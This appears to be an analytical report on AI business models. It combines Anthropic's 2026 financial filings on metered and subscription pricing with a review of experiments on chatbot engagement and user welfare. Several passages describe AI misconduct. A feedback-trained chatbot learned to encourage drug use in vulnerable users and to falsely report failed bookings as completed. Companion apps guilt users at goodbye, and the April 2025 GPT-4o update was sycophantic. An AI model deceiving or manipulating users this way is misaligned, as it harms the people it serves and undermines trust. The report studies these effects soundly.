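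A company can recover an early loss without raising its price. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month and costs $250 to serve, so the company loses $600 in a year. If the serving cost then halves to $125, the company gains $75 a month at the old fee and recovers its loss in eight months. Sony's margin on the PlayStation improved in much the same way. CodeSOTA cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from 38% to 70% in a year, which means the cost of serving each dollar of sales fell from 62 cents to 30. Cheaper tokens may not make subscribers cheaper to serve, however, if people hand more of their work to agents.

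Raising prices also works only if customers stay. TechSpot reports that Lindy, a start-up that sells an AI assistant, moved all of its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) describes other firms turning to Chinese and open-source models to get more from their budgets. These businesses can easily switch their software to another model, whereas a person with years of saved conversations might accept a larger price rise before leaving.

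OpenAI's retreat in October suggests it doubted that even its $200 subscribers would accept half the allowance. A cut would be better evidence of lock-in if the company kept it while a competitor offered clearly more for the same fee. Anthropic's September reduction does not qualify, because weeks later its plans were still the more generous on everyday models. OpenAI's November correction might qualify, but on 1 December its subscribers were still finding out how long the new allowance lasted.

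## What metered prices and company accounts show

A metered plan, unlike a flat subscription, charges for every request. That makes metered tokens the closest thing in AI to printer ink, though whether their margin is similar depends on what they cost to serve.

The best evidence is Anthropic's share prospectus, which the company filed on 26 October 2026 and updated with third-quarter results a week later (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, while OpenAI has a far larger consumer audience, so these accounts are a better guide to metered AI than to chatbots.

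### Anthropic's revenue and costs

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |

The second-quarter ratio comes from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The third-quarter computing cost comes from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the filing. The first-quarter computing cost is the half-year total of $8.945 billion, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), minus the second-quarter cost.

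Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but most of it reflects the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares, which has little to do with selling tokens. The third-quarter operating loss is more relevant. Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Without the donation charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

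Metered fees brought in $26.3 billion over the nine months, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21%, according to Sacra. That is about twice the share in SemiAnalysis's rough estimate, which gave subscriptions 10% of Anthropic's revenue. (SemiAnalysis may have counted only individual plans and left out the seats that businesses buy.)

The higher share strengthens the case that Anthropic's paid plans as a group do not lose money. In the first half of the year, Anthropic had about $3.2 billion in revenue other than metered fees and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to all its customers. Even if subscribers had used all those tokens, their fees would have covered the cost.

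### What the 85% margin measures

Coverage of the filing emphasised an 85% margin, as in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. SemiAnalysis uses the figure for the gross margin on inference, according to *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, 许's Chinese-language account of a discussion among the firm's analysts. That is consistent with Anthropic spending 15% of its revenue on serving tokens in the first half.

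The margin shrinks as more costs come off.

| Costs subtracted from revenue, first half of 2026 | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|
| Serving tokens to customers | 85% |
| All computing and infrastructure | 45% |
| Operating costs, leaving out share-based pay and some non-cash charges | 10% |
| All operating costs | −4% |

Razor-and-blades pricing depends on the profit from each additional refill, so the first row is the relevant one, but that row combines metered customers with subscribers. SemiAnalysis's estimate of subscribers' computing use suggests that they account for 40% of the serving cost. If so, metered customers paid $13.1 billion for tokens that cost $1.4 billion to serve, and Anthropic would have kept about 89 cents of each metered dollar and 70 cents of each subscription dollar after serving costs.

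On that estimate, serving a metered token costs about 11% of its price, which is close to the lower of the two rates in the subscription calculations and leaves a margin of about 89%. The hypothetical $25 cartridge that cost $5 to make had a margin of 80%, and Yang estimated margins of 21% and 30% for Gillette's cartridges. The second link in the claim about AI, a high margin on recurring fees, therefore holds for Anthropic's metered tokens at least as well as for blades.

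The $2.4 billion may leave out the cost of serving free users, which a company can treat as marketing or research. If free users cost Anthropic another $2 billion, the margin would fall to 73%, which is still high.

The high margin is also recent. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135% in a year, which implies that it was about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue was then only $1.16 billion, so Anthropic kept about 12 cents of each dollar after serving costs. A year later, revenue was $15.1 billion higher and serving costs were $1.4 billion higher, so it kept about 91 cents of each additional dollar. A printer maker charges a high price for ink from the start, but Anthropic's margin widened because serving costs fell sharply relative to revenue. 许 reports that revenue per megawatt of inference computing rose from about $16 million to more than $60 million in a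 year, which the analysts attribute to better hardware, software and models.

Average margins can be a poor guide to the profit on the next token. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its computing costs by $4.3 billion, so computing costs rose by about 80 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. Some of that computing went to research, so 80 cents overstates what the extra tokens cost. But a company that has run out of chips and must rent more at short notice earns less from another request than its average margin implies.

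### Margins that pay for research

Anthropic's largest source of income involves no upfront loss like the one a printer maker takes on its printers. Usage-based Enterprise customers pay at least $20 a month per seat plus a charge for their tokens, and businesses that use only the API pay just for tokens.

Anthropic had $13.9 billion left after paying to serve its customers in the first half, and it spent most of this margin, $9.7 billion, on research and development. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure, but it must include other expenses, probably salaries, because the company spent $8.945 billion on all computing. The company spent about $4.9 billion on sales, administration and other costs, which left the operating loss of $0.7 billion.

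A trained model is more like the factory that makes the blades than like the razor. The company pays for it first and earns the money back through use, as with a razor, but customers never receive it. A printer maker takes a loss on every printer it sells, so it loses money on a customer who buys one cartridge and leaves. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a customer who buys $5 of tokens and leaves has still contributed more than $4 towards that cost. Drug companies recover their research costs in the same way, by selling pills for much more than they cost to make.

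Suppose a company spends $1 billion on developing a model and charges $20 for a million tokens of output, the price of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. If those tokens cost $2.20 to serve, the company keeps $17.80 per million and has to sell about 56 trillion tokens to recover the $1 billion. At a price of $10, it would have to sell about 128 trillion.

An AI company using razor-and-blades pricing would also have to sell its blades quickly, because a model earns nothing towards its own cost or its successor's once customers abandon it. Gillette's original patents protected its razor for 17 years, but *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

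Commitments to buy computing can change what the company earns from one more token, although past research spending doesn't. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027. Tully counted $630 billion of contracts in the original filing and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount. If Anthropic must pay for chips whether or not it uses them, answering another request on an idle chip costs it almost nothing extra, and a $20 batch of tokens brings in nearly $20 of profit.

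These contracts give Anthropic a strong reason to want more use. In a passage of the prospectus that Kahn quotes, the company warns that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate enough cash to pay for them. So the third link in the claim, that profit rises with use, is true of metered AI. But it is also true of any business that has high fixed costs and charges by the unit, such as an airline or a power station, whether or not it sells a cheap entry product.

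Metering also makes it costly to enforce rules. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, most of which would be profit if these customers cost as little to serve as others. By contrast, a company may save money by banning a very heavy subscriber on a flat plan. The estimate doesn't separate dangerous uses from breaches of commercial terms. Anthropic disclosed it to investors as a risk, which suggests that the company expects to lose some of this revenue.

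Anthropic may not pursue profit as single-mindedly as this arithmetic implies. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the law requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated public purpose. Directors can therefore turn down profitable business but aren't obliged to in any particular case.

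### From flat plans to metering

Agents have made flat fees harder to sustain. An agent may call a model many times while it reads files, edits them, runs tests and checks its work, so computing use can grow even if the number of users doesn't. A metered plan charges the customer for this extra use, and the seller profits from it.

Suppose an employee gives an agent a job that uses $5 of tokens at API prices, and the tokens cost Anthropic 55 cents to serve. If the employee has a flat-rate seat with allowance to spare, Anthropic spends the 55 cents and receives no extra revenue. If the employer pays by use, Anthropic earns $4.45 after the serving cost.

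In 2026 several coding products moved towards metered pricing. GitHub Copilot adopted credits, which OpenAI also sells for Codex. Anthropic went further by making subscribers pay separately for Fable 5 soon after its launch. It had partly reversed this by October, when its plans included the next version, Fable 5.1, up to a cap.

In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview from before the filing, the analyst Harrison Rolfes predicts that the change will go further and subscriptions will disappear. The accounts show no sign of this so far. Subscriptions made up about 20% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and about 22% in the third quarter.

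Sacra describes the usage included in a subscription as an "entry point for adoption", and extra usage and larger plans as the way to earn more from the same customer. This is the part of Anthropic's business most like razor-and-blades pricing, but the resemblance is limited because the entry point already makes money on average. Further use by the heaviest users would lose the company money, but it is profitable when they pay for it with credits.

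### How easily metered customers can leave

A printer maker can design its printer to reject other firms' ink. With an API, the equivalent of the printer is the software that sends requests to a model, but the customer builds that software and can usually adapt it to use a rival's model. The AI company hasn't given the customer a discounted device and has no similar way to block rivals.

Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models appear. Customers can also buy Claude without a direct contract with Anthropic, through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can sell competing models too. Spellbook, a company that reviews contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI when Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

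Models that anyone can download are the nearest equivalent of compatible cartridges. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. American firms such as Fireworks run the newer Kimi K3 on computers in the United States and promise not to keep customers' data, which removes one reason a business might avoid a Chinese model. Like a seller of compatible ink, Fireworks didn't have to pay for the original product, so it needs to cover the cost of computing but not the cost of training Kimi.

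This competition has lowered prices. A million output tokens from Anthropic's Opus models cost $25 in June and cost $20 with Opus 5.5. If serving them costs $2.20 at both prices, Anthropic needs to sell 28% more tokens to make the same profit. The company told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts together reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is only about 3% of the quarter's revenue, but a seller whose customers were firmly locked in would have had little reason to give it up.

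Customers also respond to quality. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) partly attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to users disliking several versions of Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Revenue still grew by 47% in three months, so this is at most evidence that some customers took new work elsewhere.

Other features of AI products do make customers slower to leave. A business that uses Claude may have given it company files, saved instructions for recurring work and connections to other software. Anthropic also rents out the environment that agents run in, for 8 cents per active hour on top of the token fees. A customer who has set up an agent there would have to rebuild and test it to move elsewhere. But a connection built for Claude can often also work with another model, because Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting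 models to tools and data, is open to other companies.

The cost of switching providers is mostly a one-off, whereas the saving grows with use. If a rival charged 20% less, a business that spends $2 million a year on tokens would save $400,000 a year. It would recover a $200,000 bill for rewriting and testing its software in six months. A small firm that spends $50,000 a year would save $10,000 a year, so it would need two years to recover a $20,000 bill. Heavy users therefore have the most reason to leave, and customers who spend at least $100,000 a year provide 74% of Anthropic's revenue.

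Contracts offer another measure of lock-in. At the end of September, customers had committed to buy $13.8 billion of service that Anthropic had not yet provided, equal to less than 11 weeks of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The amount had grown from $10.8 billion in June, as Anthropic offered large customers discounts for signing longer deals. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from the consultancy Forrester, recommends that businesses resist long-term contracts to limit lock-in.

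Customers are free to leave, but so far those who stay have spent far more each year. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers who together spent $1 a year earlier now spend $9. If this rate applied to everyone who was a customer in the third quarter of 2025, their spending would have grown from $1.4 billion to about $12.4 billion, nearly three-quarters of the total a year later. In a discussion reported by 许, analysts point out that metered customers can spend more without any further sales effort.

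Such growth could come from lock-in or from customers finding more work worth paying for. High retention while a rival offered a clearly better or cheaper model would be stronger evidence of lock-in. When Anthropic faced stronger rivals in the third quarter, it was still growing fast and cutting its prices.

### Counting and controlling the tokens

Customers who pay by the token know the price of each token, but the model largely determines how many tokens a task takes, and therefore how much they spend on it.

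A model with a lower list price can cost more to use if it needs more tokens to do the same job. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 costs $10 per million tokens of output, half as much as Opus 5.5. If Sonnet took 50,000 tokens to finish a job that Opus finished in 20,000 (hypothetical figures), the output would cost 50 cents with Sonnet and 40 cents with Opus. In a Stanford-led study of what models actually cost to use, the model with the lower list price was the more expensive one in 32% of comparisons.

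This can happen without any dishonesty, because a weaker model may need more attempts or write out more of its reasoning before it answers. But a company that compares suppliers by list price alone would choose wrongly in nearly a third of such cases, and sellers would have less reason to make their models economical. Printer buyers who don't know the cost of printing make a similar mistake, though AI customers can correct theirs after the first bill.

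A dishonest supplier could go further and overstate the count. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Velasco and colleagues also considered a company that has to disclose how the model produced its answer. Such a company would struggle to calculate the largest overcharge that would escape suspicion, but it could still overcharge significantly with a simpler method.

The profit from overstating token counts would be large relative to the effort. If serving tokens costs 11% of their price, a company that honestly sells $100 of them keeps $89. If it overstates the count by 10%, it collects $110 for the same work and keeps $99, so its profit rises by 11%. Because the margin is so high, making the answers 10% longer instead would raise profit by almost as much, 10%, even though the company has to generate the extra text.

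As a remedy, Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character. If a token averages four characters, a price of $20 per million tokens equals $5 per million characters. A 400-character answer costs 0.2 cents at either rate if the company reports 100 tokens. If it reports 130, the bill rises to 0.26 cents under token pricing but stays at 0.2 cents under character pricing. Longer answers still cost more, so character pricing does nothing about wordiness. It also works less well for hidden reasoning, because customers can't see the text to count its characters.

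Outside auditors could help detect false token counts. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Velasco and two colleagues describe a method for a trusted auditor to do this, which needed fewer than about 70 answers in their tests. In November Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that lets a company prove which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. That would address a different form of cheating, charging for one model and using a cheaper one. Sacra notes that Anthropic has no plans to use the prototype itself.

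None of this research found that Anthropic, OpenAI or any other named company falsifies its token counts. If an auditor caught a large supplier doing so, the supplier could lose customers worth millions of dollars a year.

### Businesses pay most of the bill

Anthropic has about 11,900 customers who spend at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier. They spend an average of about $2.2 million each. Its other customers, who number about 40 million, spend an average of about $230 a year, close to the price of a $20 monthly subscription. Metered revenue therefore comes mostly from organisations that can compare suppliers, set budgets and cancel projects.

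Forrester reports that some organisations have cut back because of the cost of usage, and Rolfes's interviewer at Morningstar mentions corporations that complained about costs after the shift to usage-based pricing. Standard economic theory predicts that customers will cut back when a refill carries a high margin.

Businesses don't always watch their AI spending closely, however. Analysts estimate that Anthropic's Fortune 500 customers spend an average of less than 0.1% of their total costs on Anthropic (许). A finance department may not check such a small expense closely, particularly when it is growing in many teams at once. The person who decides how much to use is also rarely the one who pays. An engineer who sets an agent to work overnight on a minor problem might waste $300 of the employer's money. If serving costs 11% of the price, $267 of that would be profit for Anthropic.

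The fourth link in the claim is that a company promotes use that harms users. In such cases, the harm is mostly wasted money. The engineer doesn't crave running the agent or lose sleep because of it. The employer can recover from the waste by capping the budget, but that wouldn't work for someone who has come to depend on a chatbot for companionship.

The two problems can occur together when a business builds a consumer product on a metered model. A firm that runs a companion chatbot through an API pays its supplier for each message, so it has a reason to limit conversation unless its users or advertisers pay more than each message costs. If they do, both the firm and its supplier profit from longer conversations, although the supplier did not design the companion.

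## What experiments show about engagement and user welfare

Harm to someone who relies on a chatbot for advice or company is harder to detect than wasted tokens, which an employer can find on a bill. The best way to look for it is to assign people at random to chatbots that behave differently and see how they fare. Such experiments have found that some designs make people use a chatbot more, some leave people worse off, and some do both. Only designs that do both can support the fourth link in the claim about AI, that companies promote use that harms users.

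### Choosing answers that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to lengthen these conversations. For each message from a user, the chatbot drafted four answers, and a second, smaller model chose which one to show. Chai had trained this model on millions of past answers, counting an answer as engaging if the user kept writing after it. In one test, users assigned to this system had conversations 51% longer than users of the same chatbot without it. The largest increase in any test was 70%.

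Chai also ran a thirty-day test on new users, with three versions of the second model.

| What the second model tried to predict | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of new users would normally be active on day 30, a 30% increase brings that to 13%.

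Users ask for a different answer when they dislike the first one, so a chatbot that avoids answers they would reject may be better for them. The version designed to do this hardly lengthened conversations, but it improved retention twice as much as the version designed only to lengthen them. It would suit a company that sells flat-rate subscriptions and depends on renewals.

Drafting four answers and showing only one is also expensive. Suppose a conversation normally has 20 messages, and each brings in advertising revenue a and costs c to answer. The company then earns 20(a − c). If conversations become 50% longer but each message costs four times as much to answer, the company earns 30(a − 4c), which is higher only if a is more than ten times c. Chai could have lengthened conversations further by drafting 16 answers, but it stayed with four because of the cost and the delay. Training the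 chatbot to write engaging answers would avoid most of this expense.

Chai did not measure welfare. Users could rate individual answers, but 84% of rated answers received the top score, so the ratings could hardly have shown whether users had regrets. Someone enjoying a story and someone neglecting their sleep would both have counted as a success.

### Training a chatbot on approval

A company can also train a chatbot on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up, which cost almost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot might learn from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and used other models to play the users and rate its answers.

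In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated it more highly if it encouraged them to give in. In another, the chatbot tried and failed to book a ticket, and users disliked hearing about errors. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the first setting susceptible to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what they wrote about themselves. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change. Filtering the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task it taught the chatbot to talk customers out of travelling instead of lying to them.

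This experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance that some of them would reward harmful answers. It shows that a model can learn through training to identify such people if they exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are. If they made up two per cent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, there would be 24 million of them. The result doesn't depend on how the company earns money, because a company can train on ratings whether it sells subscriptions, tokens or advertising.

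### Flattery in a single conversation

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how 2,405 Americans responded to sycophancy. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that either took their side or criticised them.

After eight exchanges, people in the flattered group rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people in the criticised group. They were also half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. Yet they trusted the chatbot 8% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

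In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They read either a critical or a flattering answer, then wrote to the other party. Three-quarters of those who read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who read a flattering one. People trusted an answer less if they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

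A single design therefore made people keener to return and less willing to mend a conflict. But these are stated intentions after one conversation, and the experiments had no neutral chatbot. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the critical version in the live chats had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from harsh criticism making people more apologetic, not from flattery making them less so. (The researchers had tried neutral answers, but readers often took them as approval.)

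Whether the flattered participants were worse off is also debatable. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may not have owed an apology. If a participant did owe one, much of the harm would fall on the other person.

### Flattery over three weeks

In a later series of experiments, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison with a neutral chatbot, which gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. To make it neutral, they had to remove flattering language from its answers in a second pass.

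The researchers' longest experiment lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 Americans. Participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, except for a control group that used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

| Outcome, flattering compared with neutral chatbot | Result |
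|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale |
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot for advice | 0.37 points smaller |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference |

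The fall in social satisfaction was about a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 42nd percentile. The researchers had planned this measure as exploratory, so it deserves less weight than their four main outcomes. Of those four, only the preference for advice changed. Participants' general emotional well-being did not depend on which chatbot they used.

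Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which 1,099 people discussed conflicts in a single conversation. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot were no more likely than the neutral group to blame the other person, and no worse at seeing that person's side. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, but this result adds to the suspicion that criticism caused part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found.

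In another experiment, 500 participants compared all three versions by talking briefly to each without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They chose it mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the other participants to say that it had given the most useful advice.

### Warmth, voice and memory

A chatbot can encourage attachment by, for example, joking, claiming feelings or talking about itself, even if it doesn't flatter the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

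People found the warm versions more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the difference had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Attachment lasted longer, with users of warm versions 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in AI companionship in future. They did not find the warm versions more helpful. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put some people off.

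Warmth had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect over four weeks is unlikely. But people who talked about emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

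Because averages could hide a minority who fare badly, the researchers looked for participants who became sadder about ending conversations while liking the chatbot less, a pattern they associate with dependence. It appeared in 23% of participants. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also talked about emotional matters. The pattern is close to regretted use, but it is based on the direction of small changes and is not a diagnosis.

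For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or in one of two voices. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused heavy use rather than resulted from it. The researchers argue that high usage alone cannot explain how people fare.

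Surveys that follow users over time have the same problem. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), how intensively people used a companion chatbot did not directly predict their later well-being. Heavier users later spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being, but this indirect effect was only −0.02, compared with a coefficient of 0.73 for earlier well-being.

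Memory might also make a chatbot hard to leave. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. For some people, the chatbot had access to their earlier conversations; for others, it had their answers to a long questionnaire; for the rest, it had neither. This information affected how people sought advice and shared information, but changes in how close they felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it came mainly from repeated use. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory had little effect on attachment or health. But five days or four weeks may be too short for saved conversations to become hard to give up.

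### Making it harder to say goodbye

Companion apps are the clearest case of chatbots working against what a user has just decided. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 1,200 times in all. The chatbots answered 37% of these goodbyes with an emotional appeal, such as trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving or offering to show them a selfie.

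Users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations in the three sets of chatbot conversations the researchers examined. If users of all six apps behave similarly, these appeals would appear in about 4% to 9% of conversations. Goodbyes were more common in long conversations, so the most engaged users would see the most appeals.

The researchers then tested the appeals in experiments with 3,300 American adults. People who received them were up to 14 times as engaged after saying goodbye as people who received an ordinary farewell. The ratio is so large partly because people normally do little after saying goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In the final experiment, the appeals also made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to abandon the app and more likely to criticise it to others. Needy or coercive messages provoked the strongest reactions.

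A company could easily lose money this way. Suppose an appeal leads to five more messages, each earning the company 1 cent after costs. If the user is worth $50 in future profit, the 5-cent gain disappears once the appeal makes that user 0.1 percentage points more likely to leave for good. The tactic makes more sense for an app that relies on advertising and expects most users to leave soon anyway. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, but they did not vary the source of income, so their experiments cannot show whether it explains the appeals.

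### Whether the same design raises use and harms users

| Design | Effect on use | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Answers chosen to prolong conversation (Irvine and colleagues) | More messages and return visits | Not measured |
| Flattery instead of criticism (Cheng and colleagues) | Greater intention to return | Less willingness to repair a conflict |
| Flattery instead of neutrality (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Preferred by most people in a separate experiment | Slightly lower social satisfaction, no difference in well-being |
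| Warmth instead of coldness (Kirk and colleagues) | More interest in AI companionship | No average difference in health |
| Emotional appeals at goodbye (De Freitas and colleagues) | More activity after the goodbye | Anger and a sense of manipulation |

The goodbye experiments come closest to showing both increased use and harm to users, because they measured what people did and how they reacted, and the extra use began after people had said they wanted to leave. But the harm was minor, since it amounted to a few irritating minutes. The experiments on flattery found more serious effects, although they measured intentions and preferences instead of use. No experiment here shows a design that increases chatbot use for weeks and lowers users' well-being by the end.

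The longer trials could not have shown whether overuse harms people. Kirk, Ibrahim and Akbulut's teams all fixed the number of conversations in advance to make the comparison fair, and Ibrahim and Akbulut's teams paid participants to complete them. Any harm they found came from the chatbot's design rather than from overuse. To test for overuse, researchers would have to let people choose how much to use different designs, or randomly assign different amounts of use. Kirk's team did compare a month of daily conversations with a single conversation. Emotional health was about the same after a month of emotional conversations and slightly better after a month of political ones. But the two groups came from separate trials, so participants were not randomly assigned between them.

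Most participants were also ordinary adults in Britain or the United States, so the results provide little evidence about children or people in a mental health crisis, who might be among the few users that a chatbot trained on approval learns to exploit.

### How people say they would pay

None of these experiments varies how the company earns money. In *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, Rosendo-Rios and Shukla did vary the payment plans, but the plans were hypothetical. They asked about 300 Americans to imagine that ChatGPT had introduced new plans and to choose one. When the choice was between a free plan and a $20 subscription, 66% chose the free plan. When the list also included a free plan with advertising, 70% chose it, 18% chose the plain free plan and 12% chose the subscription.

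This experiment is weak evidence that people accept advertising. The plan with advertising included the newest model and all its features, while the plain free plan had an older, limited model, so participants may have wanted the better model. They also paid nothing and saw no advertisements. The experiment is better suited to its narrower question of whether people are drawn to an option between two extremes.

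A second experiment added a $10 plan with fewer advertisements. The free plan with advertising was still the most popular, but only 30% chose it, and 27% chose the plain free plan. Small changes to the list of plans can therefore alter what people say they want.

Later experiments in the series varied the advertisements. Longer advertisements led to higher engagement than shorter ones, but the researchers defined engagement as a person's immediate experience of a task, so the result doesn't show that people would use the chatbot more or be better off.

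### An experiment on the source of income

Researchers could test the fourth link by training copies of one chatbot to maximise profit under different payment schemes. They would reward each copy based on what a company would earn under its scheme, then give the copies to different people.

| Way of earning money | Reward during training |
|---|---|
| Refills | Price of each extra pack of credits, minus serving costs |
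| Flat subscription | Profit from renewals, minus serving costs |
| Metered fees | Price of the tokens used, minus serving costs |
| Advertising | Income from advertisers, minus serving costs |

Participants would not know which copy they had. All would pay the same fee, because a charge per message would discourage people from writing, which could hide the effect of a chatbot's attempts to keep them talking. A second set of groups could pay the actual prices, to show how the two effects combine.

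People would use the chatbot as much as they liked for several months, while another group would have no access to it. Researchers would record their use, sleep, loneliness and time with friends, and ask how much of that use they regretted. If razor-and-blades pricing leads to harmful overuse, the refill copy should produce more regretted use than the subscription copy. If all four copies were equally flattering and hard to leave, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as how people respond to praise.

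The training might produce a harmful chatbot, so researchers would first need to test each copy on simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did, and stop the human trial if participants began to suffer. By a standard rule of thumb, they would also need about 16 ÷ d² participants per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2, the size of the fall in social satisfaction, would require 400 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would require 6,400, still fewer than the 10,000 new users in each group of Chai's retention tests.

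## What deployed chatbots and company records show

An experiment can show how a flattering chatbot affects people, but not why a company would release one. OpenAI released a flattering chatbot in April 2025, withdrew it within days and published an account of its mistakes. Reporters later interviewed the employees involved, so the case is unusually well documented.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

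On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this behaviour began in training. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

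An example with invented scores shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 6 and the flattering one 9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.6 to 6.6. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.5 to 7. The model starts to learn flattery once ratings make up more than 40% of the total, even though nobody decided that it should.

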